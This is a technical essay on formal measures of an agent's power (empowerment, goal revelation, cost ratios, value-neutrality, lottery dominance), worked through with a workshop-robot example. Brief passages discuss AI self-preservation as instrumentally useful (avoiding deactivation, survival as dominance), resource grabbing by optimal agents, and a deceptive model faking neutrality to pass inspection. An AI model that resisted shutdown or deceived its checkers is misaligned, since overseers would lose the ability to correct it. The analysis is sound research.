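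The example is persuasive because people can plan around a certain outcome, but it is less persuasive as a claim about how many goals a person can achieve. If the person is equally likely to want any of the four outcomes, the chance of getting the right one is 1/2 in both cases. The coin tosses give the person an even chance whichever outcome they want, while the certain outcomes guarantee success if they want one of two outcomes and rule it out if they want either of the others. Counting the certain outcomes as more power may be sensible for guiding an assistant, but for classifying interventions it builds in a preference for one of the two answers.

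The argument for $\zeta = 2$ is also about symmetry, not breadth. A person who can bring about any of $k$ mutually exclusive goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If each goal instead comes about with probability $1/k$ whatever the person does, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$ bits. Heitzig and Potham see this as the opposite extreme, where nature has all the power. Only $\zeta = 2$ puts it as far below zero as complete control is above.

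### Empowerment

A third measure does without goals altogether. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure of how much influence an agent's actions can have on what happens next. They treated the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the messages sent and the resulting states as the messages received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, or the largest number of bits about the actions that the states can carry:

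$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \; \mathbb{I}(A; S').$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(A;S')$ is the *mutual information* between actions and resulting states, the average amount by which seeing the state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) explains that one can use either a single action and the next state or a sequence of $n$ actions and the state that follows.

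Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions have no effect, and $\log_2 N$ bits if the agent can bring about any of $N$ distinguishable states with certainty. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), this capacity is a property of the agent's body and surroundings, and the agent's policy may use much less than all of it.

In the corridor, opening the third door raises empowerment from 1 bit to $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits, and repairing the faulty steering raises it from 0.189 bits to 1 bit. So empowerment separates the two interventions, which POWER could not, but the difference has nothing to do with how many goals each one helps. The comparison shows only that noise in the steering reduces channel capacity very quickly.

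POWER and individual power both start from one number for each goal, so we can write down the effect profile before averaging or summing. Empowerment isn't defined in terms of goals, so it has no effect profile. We can use it to measure how much an intervention increased the agent's influence, but not to tell which goals benefited.

Turner and colleagues have other objections to empowerment. The number of steps $n$ is arbitrary, and in one of their examples empowerment depends on whether $n$ is even or odd, so it has no limit as $n$ grows. In another example, an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one. Empowerment is the same whether or not the agent can choose the two states independently, although choosing them independently clearly gives it more control. They accept that considering whole trajectories instead of final states could fix this.

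Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment in the simple case where the agent acts once, each outcome is a goal, the person is fully rational and $\zeta = 1$. With the faulty steering, for example, each room has a capability of 0.75, so individual power is $\log_2 1.5 = 0.585$ bits, while empowerment is 0.189 bits.

### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures more generally, through a quantity they call *goal revelation*. Imagine an observer who knows the list of $N$ possible goals, considers them equally likely, and watches what happens while a person pursues one of them. Goal revelation is the average number of bits the observer learns about which goal it was. In symbols it is $\mathbb{I}(G;\xi \mid s)$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the sequence of states, or trajectory, that follows from $s$. They use the version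 of empowerment that looks at whole trajectories and lets each action depend on what has happened so far. Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

$$B(s) \;\le\; \mathbb{I}(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathbb{I}(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The information that the person's actual actions pass on to the trajectory lies between goal revelation and empowerment. It can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum of this information over all the ways the person could act, including the way they actually do. It can't be less than goal revelation, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

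At the bottom is a floor $B(s)$ that depends only on individual power and the number of goals. Suppose no trajectory can satisfy two goals at once. The observer can then guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal came about. The chance that this guess is wrong is at most $p = 1 - 2^{I(s)}/N$, which for $\zeta = 1$ is one minus the average capability. A result in information theory called Fano's inequality turns a low rate of wrong guesses into a minimum amount of information:

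$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(p) - p \log_2 (N-1),$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, and the floor is zero if $p$ is no better than guessing at random. With two goals and a capability of 0.9 for each, the floor is 0.531 bits.

So people who can attain their goals must also reveal them, and must have had some influence on the world. But the lower bound depends only on the capabilities' combined total, so even the end of the chain that involves attainment leaves out how the capabilities differ between goals. With $\zeta = 1$, for example, capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give the same lower bound as 0.7 and 0.7.

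### Influence without attainment

None of the inequalities holds in the other direction, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong. In one, a machine can set up a person's controls in either of two ways. The person has four possible goals and three time steps. Under the first set-up, the person can't attain any of the goals but can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step. That makes $8^3$ possible sequences and an empowerment of 9 bits. Under the second, the switches don't work, but the person can attain any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never attain one. That makes 13 possible trajectories and an empowerment of about 3.7 bits.

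A machine that maximised empowerment would choose the switches. Every capability would then be zero, and an observer would learn nothing from the trajectory about what the person wanted. With the other set-up, every capability is 1, and an observer would learn the goal completely (2 bits). Adding switches or time would make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

Their other example shows that an intervention can leave goal revelation unchanged while making every goal unattainable. Suppose a person with two possible goals presses a different button for each. The right outcome follows 90% of the time, and otherwise the same failure occurs whichever button the person pressed. If someone swaps the wires, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about the goal, because the outcomes still differ between the two goals. But both capabilities fall from 0.9 to zero. Goal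 revelation therefore can't show whether an intervention helps or harms, let alone whether its help is general or goal-specific.

Revelation can also be low when people aren't weak, because people with different goals may behave in the same way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most one bit about the goal. This should happen often early in a plan, when almost everyone is trying to get money or information. A generally useful resource could therefore make goals harder to tell apart for a while, because more people would pursue it first.

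They see revelation as a tool for monitoring. They derive another floor that allows goals to overlap and needs only two figures from the records of a system in use: how often people achieved the goal they were pursuing, and how many of the listed goals came about in an average session. Suppose there are ten goals, people succeed 80% of the time, and two of the ten goals come about on average, so a goal picked at random has a 20% chance of coming about. The floor is then 1.2 bits. They advise against training a system to raise this number because that would corrupt the measurement.

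### How often the measures agree

These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments. Each environment had 50 states. In each state the person could take one of eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a goal. The person always took the action most likely to bring about the goal, and $\zeta$ was 1.

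The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must. States averaged 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. The same state scored highest of the 50 on both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and on both revelation and the floor in 41.8%. The paper's comparison to a coin flip understates this agreement, since two unrelated scores would agree only 2% of the time. When the scores disagreed, the difference was usually small, and the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. Agreement across the whole ranking was weaker with more actions and outcomes.

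The set-up makes it easy for the measures to agree. Each outcome is a goal, so every switch matters to at least one goal, and nobody has swapped the wires. Real interventions often change these conditions. A software update can add a page of settings that nobody needs, or move a familiar command to where another one used to be. The measures could then disagree completely about whether the user has gained anything.

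## Measuring power by how much cheaper goals become

The workshop robot can finish all four of its jobs without the faster processor, so the processor adds nothing to the robot's power if we measure only which goals the robot can eventually attain. If we discount later success, the processor increases the robot's measured power, but the amount depends on the discount rate and on how long the job originally took. The processor halves the time for both the brackets and the boat, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ per hour, capability rises from 0.904 to 0.951 for the brackets and from 0.669 to 0.818 for the boat.

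We could instead measure how much cheaper each goal becomes. If achieving the goal $g_i$ costs $c_i$ before an intervention and $c_i'$ after it, the *cost ratio* is

$$r_i = \frac{c_i}{c_i'}.$$

The logarithm $\ell_i = \log_2 r_i$ counts how many times the cost has halved. It is 1 if the cost has halved ($r_i = 2$), −1 if it has doubled ($r_i = 1/2$), and 0 if it hasn't changed. The effect profile in logarithms is (1, 1, 1, 1) for the processor, (4, 0, 0, 0) for the jig and (1, 1, −1, −1) for the refit.

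By the early 1960s, several social scientists had proposed measuring one person's power over another by the changes the first can cause in the second's behaviour. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, argued that this leaves out two costs: the first person's cost of acquiring or using the power, and the second's cost of not complying. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, illustrates the first cost with a foreman who can make workers go without breaks but will lose the job for it, because a union representative is watching. The workers would still obey, but the foreman has less power over them than if the representative were not watching. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, pointed out pitfalls in Harsanyi's account of these costs.

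The foreman has power *over* people, whereas the robot has power *to* do things. Lovett cites Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) for this distinction. The cost ratio applies Harsanyi's idea to the power to do things. Nobody seems to have published a measure of power that averages this ratio over a family of goals, so the formulas below combine older ideas and are not an established measure.

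### Currency, standard and baseline

A cost ratio has no units, but we still have to decide what to count as a cost. Suppose the new processor halves the time every job takes but triples the electricity the robot draws per hour. Each job then uses one and a half times as much electricity, so the ratio is 2 in hours and 0.67 in kilowatt-hours. In a 2026 review of ways to measure the capability of AI agents, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses "expenditure" to mean money, time or tokens (the units of text a language model processes). To compare an agent with a human, we have to convert both expenditures into the same unit. METR adds that the figure should ideally include all costs, such as those of running experiments, and not only the agent's computation or the human's time.

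Risk can sometimes be converted into cost too. METR describes a measure by Erol and colleagues called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success to give the expected cost of succeeding, assuming the agent can keep trying and the attempts are independent. An intervention that raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, with the same cost per attempt, then has a cost ratio of 1.6. The conversion fails if the agent can't try again, for instance because a failed attempt destroys the robot.

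There is usually more than one way to achieve a goal, and what matters is the cost of the cheapest. Baldwin, in *Power and Social Exchange*, describes a customer who wants a loaf of bread from a shopkeeper. The customer could pull out a gun, beg, offer a million dollars, or pay the price on the tag. All of these might work, but the last probably has the best balance of costs and benefits, so cheaper guns would not make bread cheaper for this customer. For the same reason, an intervention can do only limited harm if the agent can reverse it. The figures for the refit assume that moving the hoists back would take at least 40 hours. If it took only three, the robot could build the boat in 43 hours instead of 80, and the ratio for the boat would be 0.93 instead of 0.5.

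The standard of success matters because an intervention may save more at one standard than at another. Suppose someone sorts the robot's parts in advance, which saves four hours however carefully it then does the job. If a rough job took 10 hours and a precise one 40, the ratio is 1.67 for the rough job and 1.11 for the precise one. METR writes $s(x)$ for the score someone achieves with an expenditure of $x$, and $s^{-1}(\bar s)$ for the smallest expenditure that achieves the score $\bar s$. It defines the *human-relative cost* of an AI agent as

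$$\frac{s_H^{-1}(\bar s)}{s_A^{-1}(\bar s)},$$

where $H$ stands for the human and $A$ for the agent. This is the cost ratio for a single task, with the replacement of the human by the agent as the intervention. It is the same at every standard only if the agent needs the same fraction of the human's expenditure for every score. METR's author thinks that on most tasks today agents do better on small budgets and humans do better on large ones. If so, replacing the human has a ratio above 1 for a modest standard and below 1 for a demanding one.

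Some of METR's other metrics avoid choosing a standard by using the whole curve. The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a human with the same budget. The *expenditure saving* is the largest amount by which the agent undercuts a human who achieves the same score:

$$\Delta x = \max_{x \ge 0}\,\{\,s_H^{-1}(s_A(x)) - x\,\}.$$

The horizon has no finite value if the agent wins at every budget, whereas METR notes that the ratio remains useful there.

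The baseline is again the situation without the intervention, which may differ from the situation before it. If the price of drill bits halved in the month the workshop got its jig, and we compared that month's spending on brackets with the previous month's, we would credit the jig with a saving that would have happened anyway.

### How the average decides the ranking

There are several natural ways to combine the ratios for different goals into one number. We can divide the average cost before the intervention by the average cost after it, or take the geometric or arithmetic mean of the ratios:

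$$R_{\text{cost}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i c_i'}, \qquad R_{\text{geo}} = \prod_i r_i^{\,w_i}, \qquad R_{\text{arith}} = \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

With equal weights on the four jobs, they rank the interventions differently.

| Average | Processor | Jig | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of average costs | 2 | 1.13 | 0.62 |
| Geometric mean ratio | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean ratio | 2 | 4.75 | 1.25 |

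The processor beats the jig on the first measure, ties with it on the second and loses badly on the third. The refit is harmful, neutral or helpful depending on the measure. People can reach these different conclusions while agreeing on every entry in the effect profile and on the weights.

The ratio of average costs depends on the total hours saved. If the four jobs arrive equally often, it is also the factor by which the robot's yearly output grows, which is probably what the workshop's owner cares about. The boat affects the ratio most because it takes 40 of the original 80 hours. A jig that reduced the time for the brackets to zero would score only 1.14, while one that let the robot finish the boat 16 times faster would score 1.88.

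The geometric mean depends on the total number of halvings, not on which goals they fall on, so a sixteenfold speed-up of any one of the four jobs scores 2. It also uses only the ratio of costs within each goal, so we could record the brackets in hours and the boat in dollars without changing the result. The ratio of average costs would make no sense with mixed units. However, the processor and the jig get the same geometric mean, even though their halvings are distributed differently. To distinguish them, we need a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation of the $\ell_i$ across goals.

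The arithmetic mean can be high even when only one goal becomes much cheaper. With 1,000 equally weighted goals, making one of them 1,000 times cheaper scores almost as high as halving the cost of all of them. This can be the right way to measure output. If the robot will spend its whole working life on one job, and we don't yet know which, the jig has a one in four chance of multiplying its output by 16 and otherwise changes nothing, so its output is multiplied by 4.75 on average.

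The arithmetic mean is hard to defend as a measure of general capability, though. The refit scores 1.25, and undoing it also scores 1.25, because the ratios of 2 and 1/2 swap. Moving the hoists into storage and back out again would therefore count as two improvements, even though the workshop ends up exactly as it was.

These disagreements arise only when the cost ratio differs between goals. If it is the same for every goal, all three averages equal that ratio, whatever the weights.

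### Adding up successive interventions

If one intervention reduces the cost of a goal from $c$ to $c'$ and another reduces it from $c'$ to $c''$, the ratios multiply, so the logarithms add:

$$\log_2 \frac{c}{c''} = \log_2 \frac{c}{c'} + \log_2 \frac{c'}{c''}.$$

We can therefore add effect profiles entry by entry. Installing the processor and then the jig gives (5, 1, 1, 1). If the refit follows, and still doubles or halves the same times, the total is (6, 2, 0, 0). Undoing the refit adds (−1, −1, 1, 1), which cancels it exactly. Weighted averages of the profiles also add, since each is a weighted sum of the entries. This is the main reason to prefer the geometric mean for tracking a long series of changes.

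The ratio of average costs also multiplies along a series of interventions, but the jig's score depends on what came before it. The jig scores 1.13 in the original workshop and only 1.04 after the refit, because the engine and the boat then take up more of the total time. The arithmetic mean doesn't multiply, since the jig scores 4.75 and the refit 1.25, a product of 5.94, but the two in succession score 8.75.

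Even on a logarithmic scale, an intervention's effect can depend on which others are already in place. Suppose a job takes eight hours of planning and two of movement, and each of two upgrades halves the planning time. The first cuts the total from 10 hours to 6, or 0.74 halvings. The second cuts it from 6 to 4, or 0.58 halvings. Either upgrade alone would have scored 0.74, so adding their separate scores would overstate their combined effect. The sum is guaranteed to be right only if we measure each intervention from the point the last one reached.

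*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a precedent for measuring ability in powers of two. It counts the possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent achieved. An outcome in the best 1/1024 of the possibilities represents 10 bits of optimization. An agent that could only pick outcomes at random would need 1,024 attempts on average to hit one that good. For such an agent, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the expected number of attempts, so an intervention that halves the expected number of attempts lowers this logarithm by one bit.

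Real agents rarely search at random, so an outcome's improbability usually doesn't match the effort needed to reach it. One reader objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Replying to another reader, Yudkowsky distinguished the measure from how much effort a problem takes, since a problem that is easy for one mind can stump another. The measure also assumes a single known preference ordering, so it doesn't weight the different goals an agent might have.

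### Goals that are impossible before or after

If the agent can't achieve a goal at all, we can call the goal's cost infinite. Suppose the robot might also want to build a steel hull, which would take 300 hours with a welder and is impossible without one. The welder's cost ratio for this goal is infinite. All three averages are then infinite too, however small the weight on the hull, and the welder's effect on the other jobs no longer changes the result.

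An intervention that makes a goal impossible has a ratio of zero for that goal. The ratio of average costs and the geometric mean both fall to zero, but the arithmetic mean barely falls. If an intervention made the brackets 16 times cheaper and the boat impossible, its arithmetic mean ratio would still be 4.5. If one goal becomes possible and another impossible, the ratio of average costs and the geometric mean are undefined.

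Averaging the time required for whichever goals are attainable at the moment doesn't solve the problem. The four original jobs take 20 hours on average, but the five jobs that are possible with the welder average 76. The welder would appear to greatly reduce the robot's power because it makes a difficult job possible.

Another option is to cap the number of hours assigned to any goal. If an impossible goal is assigned 1,000 hours, the welder's ratio for the hull is 3.3, and if it is assigned 10,000 hours, the ratio is 33, so the result depends largely on an arbitrary cap. A better cap is the amount of work the agent would have to trade to get someone else to do the job. If a shipyard would build the hull for the equivalent of 600 hours of the robot's work, the hull was never impossible, and the welder's ratio is 2. Erol and colleagues' measure, as METR describes it, similarly uses the cheapest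 producer available for each problem, whether an AI model or a qualified human expert, and then averages the cost over a distribution of problems. Adding a model to the list can never raise this cost, because nobody has to use it.

For goals with no such fallback, being impossible seems different in kind from being expensive. Lovett makes this point about influence over people. Someone who can influence a person only at a very high cost plausibly still has some power over them, while someone who can't influence them at all has none. So it's better to list separately the goals that an intervention makes possible or impossible, with their weights, and average the logarithms over the goals that are attainable both before and after it.

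For AI systems, that separate list could be the larger part of the result. METR quotes a finding by McFadyen and colleagues that the gains from one generation of models to the next come mainly from greater reach and reliability, not from greater efficiency. An average over tasks that the old model could already do would miss much of that improvement. METR points out that cost at a fixed score would be enough to measure the ability of new models if they only did the same things at a fixed fraction of the old cost.

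We also need a convention for goals that are impossible both before and after the change. If we give them a ratio of 1, adding one such goal to the robot's list, with equal weights, lowers the jig's geometric mean from 2 to 1.74. If we drop them and rescale the other weights, the jig's score stays at 2. Heitzig and Potham's axiom that unreachable goals leave measured power unchanged supports dropping them.

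### The price of the intervention

Harsanyi counted the costs of both acquiring and using power, but the cost ratio so far includes only the cost of using it. Suppose the robot has to spend eight hours fitting the processor before it can start work.

| Goal | Hours without the processor | Hours with it | Hours including the fitting | Cost ratio including the fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 10 | 5 | 13 | 0.77 |
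| Pump | 10 | 5 | 13 | 0.77 |
| Engine | 20 | 10 | 18 | 1.11 |
| Boat | 40 | 20 | 28 | 1.43 |

The processor is now worth fitting only for the engine and the boat. If fitting it took 12 hours, it would be worthwhile only for the boat, although it would still halve the working time for every job. An intervention can therefore help with every goal in the family and still not be worth the time it takes for most of them. At eight hours, the jig is worthwhile only for the brackets, and the refit isn't worthwhile for any job.

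Even whether the processor counts as an improvement now depends on which average is used. The ratio of average times is 1.11, the arithmetic mean ratio is 1.02, and the geometric mean ratio is 0.98. If the robot has to decide before it learns which job it will get, and wants to minimize its average time, it should use the ratio of average times and fit the processor, because its expected time falls from 20 hours to 18. For the same reason, it should accept any fitting time below 10 hours for the processor, but only below 2.3 hours for the jig. Once it knows it will be making brackets, those limits become 5 hours for the processor and 9.4 for the jig.

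The time spent on an improvement also matters less the longer the agent expects to use it. The robot recovers eight hours spent on the processor after two jobs of any kind. It recovers the same time spent on the jig after a single batch of brackets, but if jobs arrive at random, it has to expect at least four jobs before the jig is worth fitting. An agent that will face many different tasks therefore has good reason to spend time on general improvements that an agent with one short task would skip.

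It's best to report the time or money needed to get a resource separately from its effect profile. Otherwise the same processor would count as helping every goal when it was a gift, and as hurting half of them when the robot had to spend time installing it. We need that figure to predict what the agent will acquire, and if it is in money while the jobs are measured in hours, we also need a conversion rate.

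Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model agents that acquire things to use elsewhere. Their universe consists of separate regions, and an agent's utility is the sum of how much it values the final state of each. The resources an agent holds determine which actions it can take. These resources include technology, such as a machine that turns some materials into others. They argue that an additional resource is never detrimental, because it only adds to the possible actions. In terms of cost ratios, this means an additional resource can't make any goal more expensive. The refit doesn't contradict this, because it takes the hoists out of reach as well as bringing the fine tools closer. But many real resources are partly like the refit, in that they make some actions harder. A second hoist takes up floor space, and the robot has to work around the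 hoist even when not using it.

They call a series of actions in one region a *cheap lunch* if it uses some resources but returns them all and produces something more. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. A *free lunch* requires no resources to start with. They prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and a free lunch is available there, at least one of the agent's optimal strategies takes resources from the region, whatever the agent wants elsewhere. A cheap lunch can use only resources that the rest of the agent's plan can spare, so whether it is worth having can depend on the goal. If the plan can spare them, and the yield lets the agent do better than it could without any outside resources, then every optimal strategy takes something from the region.

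They illustrate the result with a universe made of bits. An agent can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. If the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

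The agents in this model acquire things so readily partly because they care only about the final state, not how long it takes to reach it. The processor would then be worth installing for every job, however long installation took. Solar panels give back the energy used to make them, but making them takes time, so an agent with a deadline may be better off without them.

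## Dividing an effect into a shared part and a goal-specific part

On a logarithmic scale, the processor and the jig have the same average effect and differ only in how it is spread over the four jobs. To measure the spread, we can write each entry of the effect profile as the weighted average of all the entries plus a remainder:

$$\ell_i = m + d_i, \qquad m = \sum_i w_i \ell_i.$$

The average $m$ is the *shared part* of the effect, and the remainders $d_i$ are the *goal-specific part*. The remainders always average to zero, so we measure their overall size by the standard deviation:

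$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i d_i^2}.$$

With equal weights, the jig's profile (4, 0, 0, 0) has an average of 1 and remainders of 3, −1, −1 and −1, so its deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The processor also has an average of 1, but its deviation is 0. The refit has an average of 0 and a deviation of 1, so none of its effect is shared.

A shared part of 1 is a little odd for the jig, since three of the four goals gain nothing from it. We could instead define the shared part as the smallest entry in the profile, which is the least that any goal gains. The jig's shared part is then 0, and its whole effect is specific to brackets. The spread test uses the average and the dominance test uses the smallest entry, which is why they sometimes disagree.

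### Value-neutrality

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed using the standard deviation to check part of an AI system. Hubinger hoped to split a trained model into an objective and an optimisation procedure that works out how to achieve whatever objective it receives. The people checking the model would examine the objective closely, but would only have to confirm that the procedure doesn't favour some objectives over others. Hubinger calls such a procedure *value-neutral*. If we gave copies of it to people with different values, the share of resources going to each set of values should stay the same.

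Let $f(g)$ be the policy that the procedure produces for the goal $g$, and let $V_g(\pi)$ be the discounted total that the policy $\pi$ can expect under that goal. Hubinger's measure compares this policy with a policy of doing nothing, written "no-op":

$$\text{neutrality}(f, G) = \operatorname{stdev}\,\{\, V_g(f(g)) - V_g(\text{no-op}) : g \in G \,\}.$$

A perfectly neutral procedure scores zero, so a higher "neutrality" means that the procedure is less neutral.

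Earlier impact measures, such as attainable utility preservation, took the mean size of these differences and ignored their sign. Hubinger's first version also ignored the sign, and Turner pointed out that it shouldn't. Without the sign, the refit's profile would be (1, 1, 1, 1), the same as the processor's, and the refit would count as perfectly neutral even though it doubles the time for two of the jobs.

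The measure was designed for a procedure that receives the goal as an input, whereas an intervention is usually the same whatever the agent's goal is. One commenter described a maze with half of the possible destinations behind a one-way door on the left and half behind a one-way door on the right. Going through either door is very far from neutral, but a procedure that receives the goal can be neutral because it can pick the correct door each time. To apply the test to an intervention, we hold the intervention fixed and then let the agent choose the best plan for each goal. Locking either door would then have a large spread.

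Hubinger also suggested that an action has objective impact to the extent that it is not value-neutral. A commenter objected that avoiding deactivation is good for almost every goal, so its effects should vary little between goals. Hubinger replied that the essay had mixed up two comparisons. The first is between all the agents in the world, where an AI that avoids deactivation gains resources for its own values at the expense of other agents' values. The second is between copies of one AI that serve different values, all of which benefit from staying active. The second comparison applies here because a goal family contains the goals that a single agent might have. Under that comparison, an event with a large objective impact in Turner's original sense has a large shared part and a small spread.

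### Unreachable goals and unequal scales

Another commenter pointed out that some goals can't benefit from any optimisation. Better planning helps an agent that wants to make paperclips but can't help one that wants to build perpetual-motion machines, so even a procedure we would naturally call neutral has a large standard deviation. If we add one impossible goal to the workshop list, with equal weights, the processor's profile becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and its standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.4. The commenter thought some kind of normalisation might fix this but wasn't sure how.

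We can drop goals that are impossible both before and after the intervention, but some possible goals are hard to speed up. Suppose the boat's glue takes 20 hours to dry. The processor then shortens the job from 40 hours to 30, which is 0.42 halvings instead of 1, and the processor's deviation is 0.25. I would not correct for this, because a robot whose goal is a boat does gain less from the processor.

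The goals must also be on a common scale, as Hubinger assumes in a footnote. If we measured effects in hours saved, the processor's would be 5, 5, 10 and 20, with a deviation of 6.1, and the jig's would be 9.375, 0, 0 and 0, with a deviation of 4.1. The jig would look more neutral than the processor just because some jobs take longer. Logarithms of time ratios avoid this problem.

Hubinger's own solution, in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), is to measure the AI's optimisation power for each goal in bits, as Yudkowsky did. The method ranks all possible actions by how well they serve a goal, then finds the smallest fraction $q^*$ for which picking at random from the best $q^*$ of them does at least as well as the AI. The AI then has $-\log_2 q^*$ bits of optimisation power for that goal. This puts easy and hard goals on the same scale. The AI is neutral if this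 number varies little from goal to goal.

This version also has trouble with goals like making perpetual-motion machines. No action produces any, so a random pick from any top fraction of actions does as well as the AI, and there is no smallest fraction. Hubinger suggests requiring that a pick from a smaller top fraction always do strictly better on average. Perpetual-motion goals don't meet this requirement, so the revised measure excludes them.

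We also have to decide how likely each action is before we rank them. Hubinger suggests a prior that gives more weight to simple policies. A commenter pointed out that a policy containing a description of its goal is longer if the goal is complicated, so good policies for complicated goals are rarer under this prior. The same algorithm would then seem to have more optimisation power when it pursues a complicated goal. Hubinger agreed that one should correct for the length of the goal's description. This correction cancels out if we only want the change that an intervention makes, because the description stays the same length.

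To show why neutrality matters, Hubinger imagines an AI that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells it, but is much better at making money for Google than at leaving the world in a good state. Pichai might give it a lot of power to make money without realising that this would harm his other values in the long run. The AI could obey him throughout and still cause harm, because it is more capable at some of the things he wants than at others.

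### Separating optimisation from objectives

Hubinger's proposal to inspect the optimisation procedure and the objective separately requires a model to have these parts. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), also by Hubinger, bases this assumption on a conjecture that the most competitive models will have highly coherent optimisation processes. If so, it should be possible to separate such a model into a model of the world, an optimisation procedure and an objective.

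One commenter's main disagreement with Hubinger was over whether optimisation can be separated cleanly from objectives. The commenter didn't expect that it could, and wasn't sure that value-neutral optimisation even made sense apart from an environment. Hubinger accepted that some procedures work better for some values than for others, but didn't think the problem was that bad. A procedure like "predict which action will produce the most value, and take it" could serve many values. Hubinger mainly wanted to avoid procedures that systematically favour some values, for example by working well only for those that are easy to specify.

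The commenter seems right about the environment. The processor is perfectly neutral in a workshop where every job depends on computing speed, but not in one where glue has to dry. So evidence that something is neutral in one environment may not carry over to another. The doubt about separating optimisation from objectives is a serious problem for checking a model by looking inside it. It is less of a problem for classifying interventions, because we can compare what an agent achieves for each goal before and after the intervention without knowing how it works inside. We still need to be able to give the agent different goals, or to predict what it would do if it had them.

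Hubinger intended the formula as a starting point and listed several things it still needs, including a set of goals that covers everything we care about and expected totals for situations that will arise only once the system is in use. Another commenter worried that a deceptive model would produce whatever output made it look neutral. Hubinger answered that the measure applies to the model's internal algorithm, not its output, but conceded that such deception is still possible unless the model is short-sighted.

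### Comparing sets of lotteries

The dominance test depends only on whether each goal gains or loses, not on how much. Tarsney develops this idea for all utility functions over a list of outcomes, without choosing any weights. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over the final outcomes, and $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from situation $t$ by following different strategies. If there are three outcomes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are the lotteries that give one outcome for certain. The attainable lotteries form a region of the triangle.

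Let $s$ be the agent's situation without an intervention and $t$ its situation with it. Tarsney defines several relations between them, of which three matter most here:

- *Inclusion*: every lottery in $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is also in $\mathcal{L}(t)$. The agent keeps everything it could do before and may gain something.
- *Interiority*: $\mathcal{L}(s)$ lies in the interior of $\mathcal{L}(t)$, away from its boundary. The set has expanded in every direction.
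- *Permuted inclusion*: $\mathcal{L}(s)$ fits inside $\mathcal{L}(t)$ after we relabel the outcomes, using the same relabelling for every lottery.

If inclusion holds, no goal can lose, since whatever was best for it before is still available. Conversely, if no goal can lose, inclusion holds. The agent can randomise between strategies, so $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is convex, meaning that it has no holes or dents. If some lottery in $\mathcal{L}(s)$ were missing from $\mathcal{L}(t)$, we could draw a flat boundary between that lottery and $\mathcal{L}(t)$, by a standard theorem of geometry. That boundary defines a utility function that rates the missing lottery above everything in $\mathcal{L}(t)$, so an agent with that utility function would lose. Inclusion is therefore equivalent to the version of the dominance test in which no goal may lose.

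Interiority corresponds to the stricter version, which requires a gain for every goal. Take the best lottery in $\mathcal{L}(s)$ for an agent with some utility function. Since this lottery is in the interior of $\mathcal{L}(t)$, every lottery close enough to it is also available in $t$. If the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally, we can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and get a lottery that is available in $t$ and better than anything in $\mathcal{L}(s)$. So every such agent prefers $t$.

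For example, suppose an agent can aim at any of three outcomes. It gets the one it aims at with probability 0.5, and otherwise gets one of the other two with equal probability. An intervention raises the 0.5 to 0.6. If $u_{\max}$ is the utility of the agent's favourite outcome and $\bar u$ is the average utility of all three, the agent's expected utility rises by

$$0.15\,(u_{\max} - \bar u),$$

which is positive unless the agent values all three outcomes equally.

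### Why strict dominance is rare

Tarsney suggests that resources like money, energy and computing power could satisfy interiority, and that survival could satisfy at least inclusion. A destroyed agent can bring about only the lottery that follows from doing nothing. An agent that survives could probably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options. But Tarsney acknowledges that these examples are idealised. Most choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, so real options rarely satisfy either relation.

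Even the processor doesn't satisfy interiority in the workshop. The robot can already finish any of its four jobs with certainty, so its set of lotteries contains every certain outcome and can't get larger. To see any effect, we have to include time in the outcomes or set a deadline. If the robot can take one job and must finish it within 15 hours, it can choose brackets or a pump, and the processor adds the engine. This satisfies inclusion, but a robot that wants brackets gains nothing. The jig and the refit make no difference. With a deadline of 30 hours, the processor adds the boat instead, and the refit fails inclusion because the robot can no longer finish the engine in time.

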